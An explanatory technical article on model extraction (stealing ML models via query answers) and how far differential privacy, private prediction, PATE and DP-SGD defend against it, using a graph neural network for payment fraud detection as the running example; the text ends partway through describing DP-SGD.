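# Differential privacy as a defence against model extraction, with graph neural networks as a test case

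## Model extraction, differential privacy and graph neural networks

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means building a copy of a machine learning model from its answers to queries. The owner of the original, the target model, hides its parameters and sells access through a prediction service. The attacker queries the service as a customer would and trains a copy, the surrogate, on the inputs and outputs. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that the output of a computation hardly depends on any single record in the data. Researchers have proposed two ways to use it against extraction. The owner can add random noise during training, or train the model normally and add noise to its answers. Graph neural networks (GNNs) are a demanding test of both. A GNN makes a prediction about an item by combining data from the items connected to it, and the connections are often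 as confidential as the model.

A payments firm might train a GNN on its own transaction records. Each node of the graph is an account, with features such as its age and monthly turnover, and an edge joins two accounts that have paid each other. Shops and banks pay the firm per query to learn whether an account looks fraudulent. This example is close to commercial practice. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists fraud detection in transaction networks among the uses of GNNs, and *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes cloud providers that offer pre-trained GNNs through public endpoints.

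The firm has three secrets. The first is the model's function, meaning which answer it gives for each input. This function is the firm's product, and a fraudster with a copy can test ways of disguising fraud without querying the firm's model. The second is the training records, which show, for example, that an account was once a confirmed fraud case. The third is the graph's edges, which show who pays whom. A defence may protect one of these secrets and leave the other two exposed, so a claim of protection means little unless it specifies which secret is protected.

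### How extraction works

An attacker first chooses queries. Zhao and colleagues describe three kinds: random queries from public data, adaptive queries at points where the current surrogate and the target disagree, and synthetic queries from a generator, for attackers who have no real data. The attacker then sends as many queries as the price and any rate limit allow, and stores the answers. Finally, the attacker trains the surrogate as in ordinary training on labelled data, but with the target's answers in place of the true labels. An adaptive attacker repeats these steps several times.

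Terminology varies between papers. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) surveyed more than 100 papers on attacks and defences and found the surrogate called a substitute, knockoff, clone or student model, and the target called a victim, oracle or mentor.

How much an attacker learns from one query depends on the form of the answer. A bare label ("fraud") is the least informative. Many services add a probability for each class, say 0.93 for fraud and 0.07 for legitimate, which also indicates how close the input is to the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted label changes. A service may also return an embedding, the list of numbers the network computes for a node before the final classification, for customers to use in their own models. An embedding usually contains more information than is needed to predict the label. According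 to Dai and colleagues, attacks that reconstruct a graph's links or attributes generally start from embeddings.

The gap between labels and probabilities is easiest to see in a small model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, introduced extraction through commercial prediction services, and their simplest target was logistic regression. For an input x with d features, that model computes the probability

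p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where the weights w and the offset β are the secret. Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. This is a linear equation with d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 answers are enough to solve for all of them. Suppose the model has two features. The attacker queries the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and receives the probabilities 0.622, 0.818 and 0.182. The corresponding logarithms are 0.5, 1.5 and −1.5, so β is 0.5 and the weights are 1 and −2. Three queries have given away the whole model. From labels alone the attacker would know only that the first two points lie on one side of a line and the third on the other.

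Tramèr and colleagues tried this on Amazon's service, against models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits took 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents, and the copy agreed with the target on every input they tested. Extraction still worked without probabilities, but it took more queries. For multiclass regression models, it took 26,000 queries on average to reach more than 99.9% agreement, about 100 times as many as equation solving. For neural networks with roughly a thousand parameters, 108,200 queries gave 99.16% agreement on test data. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding them to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only labels.

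Those were small models, but GNNs are vulnerable too. Zhao and colleagues ran twelve attacks on ten public graphs and found that the models were easy to steal with medium query budgets. One family of attacks achieved most of its gains within half of the largest budget. Withholding probabilities gave little protection. On a graph of computer products that customers buy together, at the smallest budget, two attacks with synthetic queries reached 67.5% agreement from probabilities and 72.9% from labels, a difference well within the variation between runs.

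### Fidelity and surrogate accuracy

Fidelity and surrogate accuracy measure how good a copy is. Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and target give the same label. Some papers call it agreement or extraction accuracy. Surrogate accuracy is the share on which the surrogate gives the correct label, regardless of the target's label. The table compares three possible surrogates on ten accounts, where F stands for fraud and L for legitimate.

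| Account | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | F | L | L | F | L | L | L | F | L | L | | |
| Target | F | L | L | L | L | L | L | F | F | L | 80% | |
| Surrogate A | F | L | L | L | L | L | L | F | F | L | 80% | 100% |
| Surrogate B | F | L | L | F | L | L | L | F | L | L | 100% | 80% |
| Surrogate C | L | L | L | F | L | F | L | F | L | L | 80% | 60% |

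Surrogates A and C are equally accurate, but a fraudster would much prefer A because it reproduces the target's mistake on account 4, a fraudulent account that passes the screening. Surrogate B detects fraud best of the three but is only a middling copy of the target.

The distinction comes from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). The paper separates thieves, who want a working product without paying to develop it, from reconnaissance attackers, who study the copy in order to attack the original. Accuracy can be enough for a thief, but a reconnaissance attacker needs fidelity, because an input that fools a faithful copy is more likely to fool the target too.

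Surrogate accuracy and fidelity can support opposite conclusions about whether a defence works. If noisy training makes the target wrong more often, a perfect copy is wrong more often too. Surrogate accuracy then falls even though the extraction has fully succeeded and fidelity is still 100%.

Fidelity figures also need a baseline. Two models that are each right on 90% of the inputs must agree on at least 80% of them, even if nobody copied anything, because both are right on at least that share. Fidelity also has a practical upper limit. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had the target's complete training data and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and still reached a fidelity of at most 93.4%, because both training runs involve randomness. Solving for the weights directly can do better. Jagielski and colleagues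 recovered a two-layer network this way, given answers in double precision. For copies made by training, though, a fidelity of 85% might be close to the best possible or barely above an unrelated model's score. A fair test therefore includes a model trained independently for the same task.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Exact statistics can reveal someone's private data even when each one looks harmless. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) gives the example of a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000. It then hires Rick and updates the figure to $505,000. Anyone can compute 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = 630,000, which is Rick's salary. DP prevents this by adding randomness, so that the published figure would have been almost as likely without Rick's data.

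Formally, a randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 10%. At ε = 1 it can change the probability by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 10 by a factor of 22,000, which is hardly a limit. At ε = 0 the output has the same distribution whatever the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. The term δ is a small allowance for failure. It should be far below 1/N for a dataset of N records, because a mechanism that publishes one randomly chosen person's complete record satisfies the definition with δ = 1/N. The bound holds whatever else the attacker knows and however much computing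 power they have.

A differential privacy guarantee depends on which datasets count as "neighbouring". Under the usual add/remove relation, two datasets are neighbours if one has a single record that the other lacks. Under the exchange relation, they have the same size and differ in one record. An exchange is a removal followed by an addition, so a budget of ε under the usual relation becomes 2ε under exchange. Graph data also requires choosing whether a record is a single edge, a node with all its edges or a whole graph. If the payments firm guarantees ε = 1 for each edge, an account with 500 edges gets much weaker protection than it would if the firm guaranteed ε = 1 for the whole account.

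For this reason, Demelius, Kern and Trügler (2023) warn in *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* that calling an algorithm differentially private does not by itself ensure a substantial guarantee. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody can re-identify a person in the database. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* to help organisations assess this kind of claim.

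### Randomised response, Laplace noise and Gaussian noise

The simplest way to achieve DP is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys about embarrassing behaviour. Suppose the payments firm uses it to answer whether two accounts have ever paid each other. The firm flips a coin and gives the true answer if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the firm flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The probability of a "yes" is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 if the edge exists and 1/4 if it doesn't. The larger probability is three times the smaller, and the same is true for "no", so the mechanism satisfies DP with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, for that edge.

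An attacker who thought the edge 50% likely and receives a "yes" should now put the probability at

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 75%.

*Lowering the cost of anonymization* explains ε as a cap on how certain an attacker can become. An analyst can still estimate totals quite well despite the noise. If 200 out of 1,000 pairs of accounts have an edge, the firm will give about 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 800 = 350 positive answers. An analyst who knows the coin rule can solve 0.25 + p/2 = 0.35 to find the true share, p = 20%.

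Numerical answers call for a different mechanism. The Laplace mechanism adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero, and gives (ε, 0)-DP. The noise has scale Δ/ε, where the sensitivity Δ is the largest change that one record can make to the true answer. If each record is one account, a count of suspicious accounts has sensitivity 1, so at ε = 0.5 the noise has scale 2 and the noisy count is within about 6 of the true count 95% of the time. Averages over many records need less noise. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* gives the example of the mean age of 10,000 people aged between 0 and 100, which has sensitivity 0.01, so at the same ε the error is at most 0.06 years 95% of the time. A prediction about one account may need much more noise than an average over thousands, since a single record can sometimes change the prediction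 a great deal.

The Gaussian mechanism uses normally distributed noise and gives (ε, δ)-DP with a positive δ. A standard choice for ε below 1 is a standard deviation of

σ = Δ₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where Δ₂ measures the largest change as an ordinary Euclidean distance. For a single count with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 this comes to 9.7, so the Laplace mechanism would be the better choice. The advantage of Gaussian noise appears when the output is a long list of numbers. If one record can change each of 10,000 numbers by 1, the Laplace mechanism has to cover the sum of the changes, 10,000, while Δ₂ is only 100. Training a neural network produces lists of this kind at every step, and DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, therefore relies on Gaussian noise.

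### Composition and post-processing

A single "yes" raised the attacker's estimate from 50% to 75%. If the attacker asks about the same edge again and the firm flips fresh coins, a second "yes" raises the ratio to 9 and the estimate to 90%, and a third raises them to 27 and 96%. This is called composition. The budgets (ε) of separate DP outputs about the same data add up, as do their δs. A service that uses ε = 0.1 for each prediction has a total budget of 100 after 1,000 predictions, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. Demelius and colleagues point out that an owner who relies on output perturbation, which adds noise to the answers of a finished model, therefore has to limit the number of predictions.

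Simple addition is pessimistic when the outputs are many and the budget of each is small. Privacy losses vary from one output to the next and partly cancel. The advanced composition theorem, one of the tools that *Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) collects in its appendix, uses this fact. For k outputs that are each (ε, 0)-DP, it gives a total of

ε_total = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1)

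at the price of an additional failure probability δ′. With 1,000 answers at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.00001, the total falls from 100 to about 26. That is a large saving and still a weak guarantee.

Post-processing a DP output cannot weaken its guarantee, provided the later computation has no further access to the data. If g is the later computation, then g(M(D)) falls in a set S exactly when M(D) falls in the set of outputs that g maps into S, and the DP inequality already covers that set. A customer can therefore round the firm's noisy figures, combine them with public records or train another model on them, and the bound for each record still holds. Releasing exact data can remove this protection. For example, if the firm publishes a noisy count today and the true count tomorrow, the guarantee for the first count no longer protects the people in it.

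### One layer of a graph neural network

A GNN works in layers. In each layer, every node collects the current values of its neighbours and combines them with its own. Dai and colleagues write this step, known as message passing, as

h_v^(k) = COMBINE( h_v^(k−1), AGGREGATE({ h_u^(k−1) : u is a neighbour of v }) ),

where h_v^(k) is the list of numbers that represents node v after layer k. Before the first layer it contains just the node's own features.

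Suppose five accounts, A to E, are linked by edges A–B, A–C, C–D and D–E. Each account has one feature, the number of payments it made yesterday: 2 for A, 4 for B, 6 for C, 0 for D and 8 for E. If the layer averages each node's value with those of its neighbours, A's value changes from 2 to (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4. The other values become 3 for B, 2.67 for C, 4.67 for D and 4 for E. A real layer also multiplies by weights learned in training and applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the most common designs, replaces the plain average with a weighted sum in which a link to a node with many neighbours counts for less.

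After one layer, the value of A depends on B and C. After two, it also depends on D, because the value of C already includes a contribution from D. In general, a node's value after k layers depends on nodes up to k steps away. If the edge between A and C is deleted, the value of A after one layer drops from 4 to 3, although the account itself has not changed. Link stealing uses effects like this to infer edges from a GNN's responses.

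The edges used to compute an answer can come from the firm or from the customer, depending on how the firm runs its model. In the transductive setting, the nodes that need predictions are already in the graph at training time. The firm's server stores the graph, so a customer sends little more than an account number and the server computes the answer from the stored edges. *CITED* (2026), a proposal for proving ownership of a stolen GNN, focuses on extraction in this setting, where the attacker's queries are nodes and edges from the target's own graph. In the inductive setting, the nodes are new to the model. A bank might send the features and edges of its own customers, and the firm's private graph then affects the answer only through the trained weights.

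Differentially private training adds noise that limits what the model's weights can reveal about the private graph. But a transductive service reads the private edges again for every query, so private training alone cannot protect them. Some services attach a customer's new account to the stored graph, so the answer depends on both the stored edges and the new account's edges.

### Where the idea of the defence came from

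Tramèr and colleagues discussed DP as a possible countermeasure in the 2016 paper that introduced extraction through prediction services. DP was an obvious candidate because some of their attacks had revealed training data along with the model. They expected it to reduce what an attacker could learn about individual training records, but not to prevent extraction, "as DP is not defined to do so".

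Their argument is a counterexample in which a training algorithm for logistic regression ignores the data and sets every weight and the offset to zero. The algorithm is differentially private with ε = 0, the strongest possible guarantee, because its output cannot depend on any record. The resulting model returns a probability of 0.5 for every input. An attacker who makes d + 1 queries obtains d + 1 equations whose only solution is zero, and so recovers the model completely. Although this model is useless, the example shows that no value of ε for the training records by itself limits the fidelity of a copy. Only experiments can show whether the noise of private training makes useful models harder to copy in practice.

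Tramèr and colleagues thought it more appropriate to apply DP to the model's parameters, so that a query would not let an attacker distinguish between two models with nearly the same parameters. They left open how this would work and what privacy budget it would need. A later proposal, boundary differential privacy, adds noise to answers near the decision boundary to protect it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists DP among the available defences, alongside perturbation, watermarking and anomaly detection.

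## What differential privacy guarantees about a stolen copy

If the payments firm trains its fraud model with differential privacy and a thief copies the model from its answers, the copy has the same privacy guarantee as the original. Neither the copy nor the answers used to make it can reveal more about any one training record than ε and δ allow. The guarantee protects the people in the data, but it doesn't protect the firm's product, since it would hold even if the firm gave the model away.

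### How the copy inherits the guarantee

Suppose the firm's training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-DP and turns the dataset D into weights θ = M(D). An extraction attack uses θ but never D, because the service computes every answer from θ, however the attacker chooses the queries. The attacker may also make random choices, such as the surrogate's starting weights. Call these choices r and imagine that the attacker draws them in advance. For a fixed r, the whole attack is an ordinary function g_r of θ, so the post-processing argument gives

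Pr[g_r(M(D)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[g_r(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible surrogates. Since this holds for each r, it also holds on average over r. The surrogate is therefore (ε, δ)-DP for the firm's training records, under the same neighbouring relation as the target.

The number of queries does not appear in the inequality. Ten million queries will usually produce a better copy than a thousand, but the bound for each training record stays the same.

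The argument holds under two conditions. First, the answers must depend on the private data only through θ. A transductive GNN service violates this condition because it reads the stored edges again for each query. Second, the attacker must have no other access to the training records. A bank that copies the firm's model might use its own customers' accounts as queries, and the copy could memorise those accounts. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) notes the same limit for models trained on privately labelled public data, which are private for the sensitive dataset behind the labels but not for the public inputs. If an account is in both the firm's training data and the bank's queries, the guarantee limits only what the firm's record adds to the copy.

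### A perfect copy with the same guarantee

A private training algorithm outputs the complete set of weights, and the DP inequality covers the whole set. The owner can therefore publish the weights without increasing ε. Anyone who downloads them has a copy with 100% fidelity, apart from rounding differences between computers. The all-zero model of Tramèr and colleagues already showed that DP permits complete extraction, but only for a model that isn't worth stealing.

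VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, is a useful model with the same property. Google trained it with differential privacy from the start and then released it openly. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) state a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments).

The guarantee protects individual sequences, not whole documents or people. Google's sampling could include one document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. The budget for changing k records together is kε, so a short document that appears in seven sequences has a bound of ε = 14, which allows a probability to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. The bound is also weaker for a long document that fills many sequences. These are worst-case limits, and the measured leak was much smaller.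 Sinha and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even counting near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model without DP had memorised some text.

The protection reduced VaultGemma's accuracy. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2, against 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without DP. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of text that the two models wrote about AI topics, and found 43.2% for VaultGemma and 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 architecture and training recipe. A downloaded copy has the same weaknesses as the original, so its fidelity is still perfect.

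Keeping DP-trained weights on a server makes copying harder, because a thief has to pay for queries and learn from the answers, but the same is true without DP. The noise added in training might give some further protection in practice, but experiments would have to test this by measuring the copy's fidelity.

### What an attacker can learn from the copy

For the people in the training data, the inherited guarantee has a concrete meaning. Suppose an attacker has the copy and wants to know whether a certain account was among the firm's confirmed fraud cases. This is membership inference. Let S be the set of copies that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of that answer when the record was in the training data, and the false positive rate (FPR) is its probability when the record was not. These are the two probabilities in the DP inequality,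 so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

With ε = 2, δ = 0.00001 and an FPR of 1%, the TPR is at most 7.389 × 0.01 + 0.00001, or about 7.4%. An attacker who mistakes one non-member in a hundred for a member can therefore correctly identify at most about seven members in a hundred.

For larger ε this inequality allows values above 100%, and a second one takes over. Applying the DP inequality to the answer "not a member" gives

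TPR ≤ 1 − e^−ε · (1 − FPR − δ).

Some papers report overall accuracy when half of the candidates are members. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) gives the upper limit on this accuracy as 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). The table shows both measures for δ = 0.00001.

| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 1% | Highest accuracy when half are members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
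| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The reliability of a "member" result also depends on what share of the candidates were in the training data. If 1% of the candidate accounts were, a "member" result from the strongest attack that ε = 2 allows raises the probability that an account was in the data from 1% to about 7%. If half were, the same result raises it from 50% to 88%. A privacy budget of 2 therefore gives good protection against a search through a large population with few members, but much less to someone the attacker already suspects was in the data.

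The limits cover every possible attack on the copy, even by someone who also kept the original answers.

### Copies of models trained without differential privacy

If the original model was trained without DP, the copy inherits no such limit. It might still seem safe, because the attacker trained it on the model's answers and never saw the firm's records. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. The paper itself connects distillation to extraction, which often works in nearly the same way but without the consent of the teacher's owner.

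The attacker first trains many pairs of teachers and students, with about half of the teachers trained on the record in question. The attacker notes the score that each student gives to the record's correct class, then fits one bell curve to the scores of students whose teachers were trained on the record and another to the rest. The curve that better fits the real student's score indicates whether its teacher was trained on the record.

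For many records, the attack worked almost as well on the student as a direct attack on the teacher. Distillation reduced the average leak but gave the most exposed records little protection. For 5% of the records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), 5 on Purchase-100 (shopping records) and 4 on Texas-100 (hospital records).

A student model can leak a record from its teacher's training data without seeing that record or anything obviously like it. In one case, the attack used predictions on ten other images to tell with 73% accuracy whether a photograph of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training data. Only two of the ten images showed birds, but several of the others had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had made the model slightly more likely to classify them as birds. The leak was worse when the student's inputs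 included near-duplicates of training records, so a thief whose queries resemble the firm's records may end up with a more revealing copy.

The attack on these students needed a lot of knowledge and computing power. The main experiments used 100 imitation models to calibrate the attack, along with the student's own training inputs. The students also learned from full probabilities, and a thief who receives only labels would probably learn less about membership. When Jagielski and colleagues sharpened the probabilities, which brings them closer to bare labels, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell to roughly a quarter of its previous value.

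Post-processing also means that the best possible attack on the student cannot beat the best possible attack on the teacher. But this gives no protection if there is no limit on what the teacher leaks, and Jagielski and colleagues recommend private training as a complement to distillation. For the payments firm, that is a good reason to use DP even if it does nothing against copying. Once a thief has a copy, the firm cannot limit queries to it or see who is using it. Demelius and colleagues note that a successful extraction can make later attacks on the training data easier, and DP bounds the damage from those attacks.

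### Hiding the model instead of the records

A guarantee that limits fidelity has to hide the model itself. One way to write it is to replace neighbouring datasets with neighbouring models. For two models f and f′ and any list of queries, the service's answers would have to satisfy

Pr[answers from f ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[answers from f′ ∈ S] + δ.

If this holds for every pair of models and ε is small, an attacker can learn almost nothing about the function, but the same is true for a customer.

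To see the cost, take a single yes/no query with a budget of ε₀ and δ = 0. Model f answers "yes" and model f′ answers "no". Suppose the service passes on the true answer of whichever model it runs with probability p. A "yes" then has probability p under f and 1 − p under f′. The guarantee requires p ≤ e^ε₀ · (1 − p), so

p ≤ e^ε₀ / (1 + e^ε₀).

Randomised response with a suitably biased coin reaches this limit, so no cleverer kind of noise can improve on it.

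Suppose the firm wants a total budget of 1 for 1,000 answers. Under basic composition, each answer gets ε₀ = 0.001, and p is 0.50025. On average, 500.25 of the 1,000 answers agree with the model, compared with 500 for coin flips.

Advanced composition helps too little to matter. With an additional failure probability of 0.00001, it allows an ε₀ of about 0.0063 per answer, which raises p to about 0.5016. The advantage over a coin flip is six times as large, but it still adds fewer than two correct answers in 1,000, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 16. If the firm used the whole budget on a single answer, that answer would be right 73% of the time. An answer that is right 99% of the time needs an ε₀ of ln 99, or about 4.6, and a thousand of them need a total ε of about 4,600 under basic composition.

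Hiding a training record can take much less noise than hiding the model itself. Models trained on datasets that differ in one account often agree on nearly every input, so a little noise can hide the difference while keeping the answers useful. Two arbitrary models may disagree on any input, and noise that hid their disagreement would also hide the answer the customer is paying for.

A weaker guarantee could cover only models with nearly the same parameters, as Tramèr and colleagues suggested. It would reduce accuracy less but would also allow good copies. If every neighbour of the firm's model agrees with it on 99% of inputs, an attacker who cannot tell the model from its neighbours can use any of them and still have 99% fidelity. Models further apart are easier to distinguish because the privacy budget grows with the number of steps between them.

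### Private prediction

Private prediction protects the training records, as private training does, but adds noise to the answers rather than during training. Under Dwork and Feldman's definition, the complete list of queries and answers exchanged between a customer and a service must be (ε, δ)-DP with respect to the training data, however the customer chooses each query. A surrogate trained on that list has the same guarantee by post-processing, even if the models behind the service are not private.

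The basic method splits the training data into separate parts and trains an ordinary model on each. The models vote on every query, and the service returns each label with probability proportional to e raised to ε₀ times its number of votes. Each record affects only one model, and so at most one vote per query, which makes each answer (ε₀, 0)-DP.

Suppose 100 models vote on an account and ε₀ is 0.1. If they split 80 to 20, the majority label is e^(0.1 × 60) ≈ 403 times as likely as the other, and the service returns it 99.8% of the time. If they split 55 to 45, the service returns the majority label only 73% of the time. A budget of 0.1 for hiding the model would have capped that rate at 52.5% for every query. Noise that hides a record can therefore leave answers almost unchanged when most of the models agree, and those answers are good training data for a thief.

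This accuracy requires a lot of data. Spreading a total budget of 1 over 1,000 answers with basic composition lowers ε₀ to 0.001. The same 99.8% reliability on an 80 to 20 split then requires 10,000 models, each with its own share of the records. Advanced composition reduces the number to about 1,600. Even a single answer can require many models. Dwork and Feldman prove that 6 · ln(4/α)/ε models are enough for an overall error of α if the true labels follow a rule the models can learn and each model has an error of at most α/4. For an error of 5% at ε = 0.1, this means 263 models, each with an error of at most 1.25%.

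Van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, compared such methods with private training. For linear models classifying handwritten digits, with ε = 1 and δ = 0, voting was the most accurate method when the service had few queries to answer, but a private training method was better beyond about 80 answers. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.00001, private training was better after only about 5 answers. Neither approach worked well on CIFAR-10, where even at ε = 5 the best private model was at least 30% less accurate than the ordinary one, which scored 86.6%.

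Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness when they increased the number of answers. With the total guarantee held at ε = 1, the accuracy of DP voting fell towards random guessing on all six of their datasets.

The resulting limit on answers would hinder a thief, but it would hinder paying customers too. And a thief may not need many answers.

### PATE: a deliberate copy of private answers

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) uses extraction as a method of private training. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced it to avoid the limit on answers. The owner trains many teacher models on separate parts of the sensitive data. For each of a small number of public inputs, the owner counts the teachers' votes for each label, adds Laplace noise to the counts and takes the label with the highest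 noisy count. A student model then learns from these labelled inputs and from further unlabelled public inputs. The owner deploys the student and keeps the teachers secret.

The privacy loss stops growing once the student model has its labels. The guarantee therefore holds no matter how many times customers query the student, and even if someone publishes or reverse-engineers the student's parameters.

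250 teachers labelled 100 images of handwritten digits, and the student reached 98.00% accuracy at ε = 2.04 and δ = 0.00001. An ordinary model trained on all the sensitive data reached 99.18%. The individual teachers averaged 83.86%, and their noisy vote was right 93.18% of the time on the test set. The student did better than the labels it learned from because it also used the structure of some 9,000 unlabelled images. A thief can use unlabelled data in the same way, so a copy trained on noisy answers can be more accurate than the answers themselves.

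If the student and the ordinary model are right on 98.00% and 99.18% of inputs, they must agree on at least about 97%. Much of that agreement reflects how easy digits are, since an independently trained model would agree nearly as often. On house numbers in street photographs, which are harder, the student reached 82.72% with 500 labels at ε = 5.04 and 90.66% with 1,000 labels at ε = 8.19, against 92.80% for the ordinary model. Both values of ε are so large that the formal guarantee gives little protection.

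The ε of 2.04 also depends on how the privacy loss is calculated. A general composition theorem would have given about 5.80 for the same 100 digit labels. Papernot and colleagues obtained the lower figure by taking into account how strongly the teachers agreed on each image. This makes the calculated ε depend on the private data, so publishing its exact value can leak a little information about that data. The reported values do not include the noise that would prevent this.

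An answer adds little privacy loss when the teachers agree, because one record can then hardly change the result. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced a new version of PATE based on this fact. It uses Gaussian noise and answers only if a noisy check finds that enough teachers agree.

Suppose 250 teachers choose between two labels and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 40. The noise reverses a 230 to 20 vote about once in 10,000 times, but it reverses a 130 to 120 vote 43% of the time. The close vote uses more of the privacy budget and is more likely to give the student a wrong label, so refusing to answer saves budget and improves the student. On the house numbers, the new version answered 3,098 queries at ε = 4.96, and the student reached 91.6%. A further variant saves budget by skipping queries on which the student already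 agrees with the teachers. A thief follows the same logic by sending only queries that the surrogate is likely to get wrong, and the 2018 paper mentions model stealing as a related problem.

PATE also works on noisier data. In one task, the student had to recognise 150 printed symbols from a dataset with at least 10% of its labels wrong. With 5,000 teachers and 10,762 answers, it reached 75.5% accuracy at ε = 2.03, compared with 82.2% for an ordinary model. PrivGNN later adapted the teacher–student idea to graphs.

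The student's accuracy does have limits. *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning* (2020) proves that PATE is in general inconsistent when no available model fits the labels perfectly, meaning that its error may stay above the best achievable level however much data it receives. This happens because the majority vote of many imperfect models can settle on a worse rule than the best single model. It doesn't limit the surrogate's fidelity, because a thief who wants to reproduce the service's behaviour is trying to copy the majority vote, including its mistakes.

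### Guessing which model is behind the service

Zhu and colleagues replaced DP with another definition, PAC privacy, to keep answers accurate over millions of queries. The owner draws 128 random halves of the data, trains a model on each and secretly picks one to run the service. The service adds more noise to an answer the more the 128 models disagree on that query, so a unanimous answer needs almost none. The guarantee limits the total information the answers reveal about which half of the data the owner picked. It is weaker than DP because it assumes this random choice, whereas DP makes no assumption about where the data came from.

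At the strictest setting, the service classified 87.79% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.80% without noise. After a million queries, no attacker could infer membership with more than 51.08% accuracy. The paper also bounds the success of "model stealing". An attacker who knows all 128 candidates has a 0.78% chance of guessing the right one before any queries and at most a 0.98% chance after a million.

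Yet the answers were good enough to train a strong copy. Zhu and colleagues had the service label 210,000 images from another collection, kept the roughly 84,000 labels that passed a statistical test of reliability, and trained a student on them. The student scored 91.86% on CIFAR-10, better than the noisy service. The paper does not report fidelity, but a student with that accuracy must agree with the service's noiseless model on at least about 87% of inputs. A thief would probably do somewhat worse, because the reliability test uses the noisy scores behind each label and customers receive only the label. The bound on model stealing is correct, but it only limits how well an attacker can guess which of 128 similar models the service runs, which a thief does not need to know to train a working classifier.

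## Training with differential privacy and measuring how well the model can be copied

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Google and Meta use it, according to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), and Meta publishes an open-source version in its Opacus library. DP-SGD limits how much each record can affect a training step, then adds noise to hide that effect. The few published experiments give conflicting results on whether the noise also makes the trained model harder to copy.

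### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training repeats one step thousands of times. The algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, a list with one number per weight for how fast the error on the batch changes with that weight. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. DP-SGD keeps this scheme but treats each example separately:

1. The algorithm picks a random batch. Each of the N training records enters it with probability q = B/N, where B is the average batch size.
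2. It computes a gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch and clips it, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a bound C to length C: gᵢ ← gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
3. It sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.
4. It divides the result by B and updates the weights.
5. After T steps, a program called a privacy accountant computes the total ε for a chosen δ from σ, q and T.

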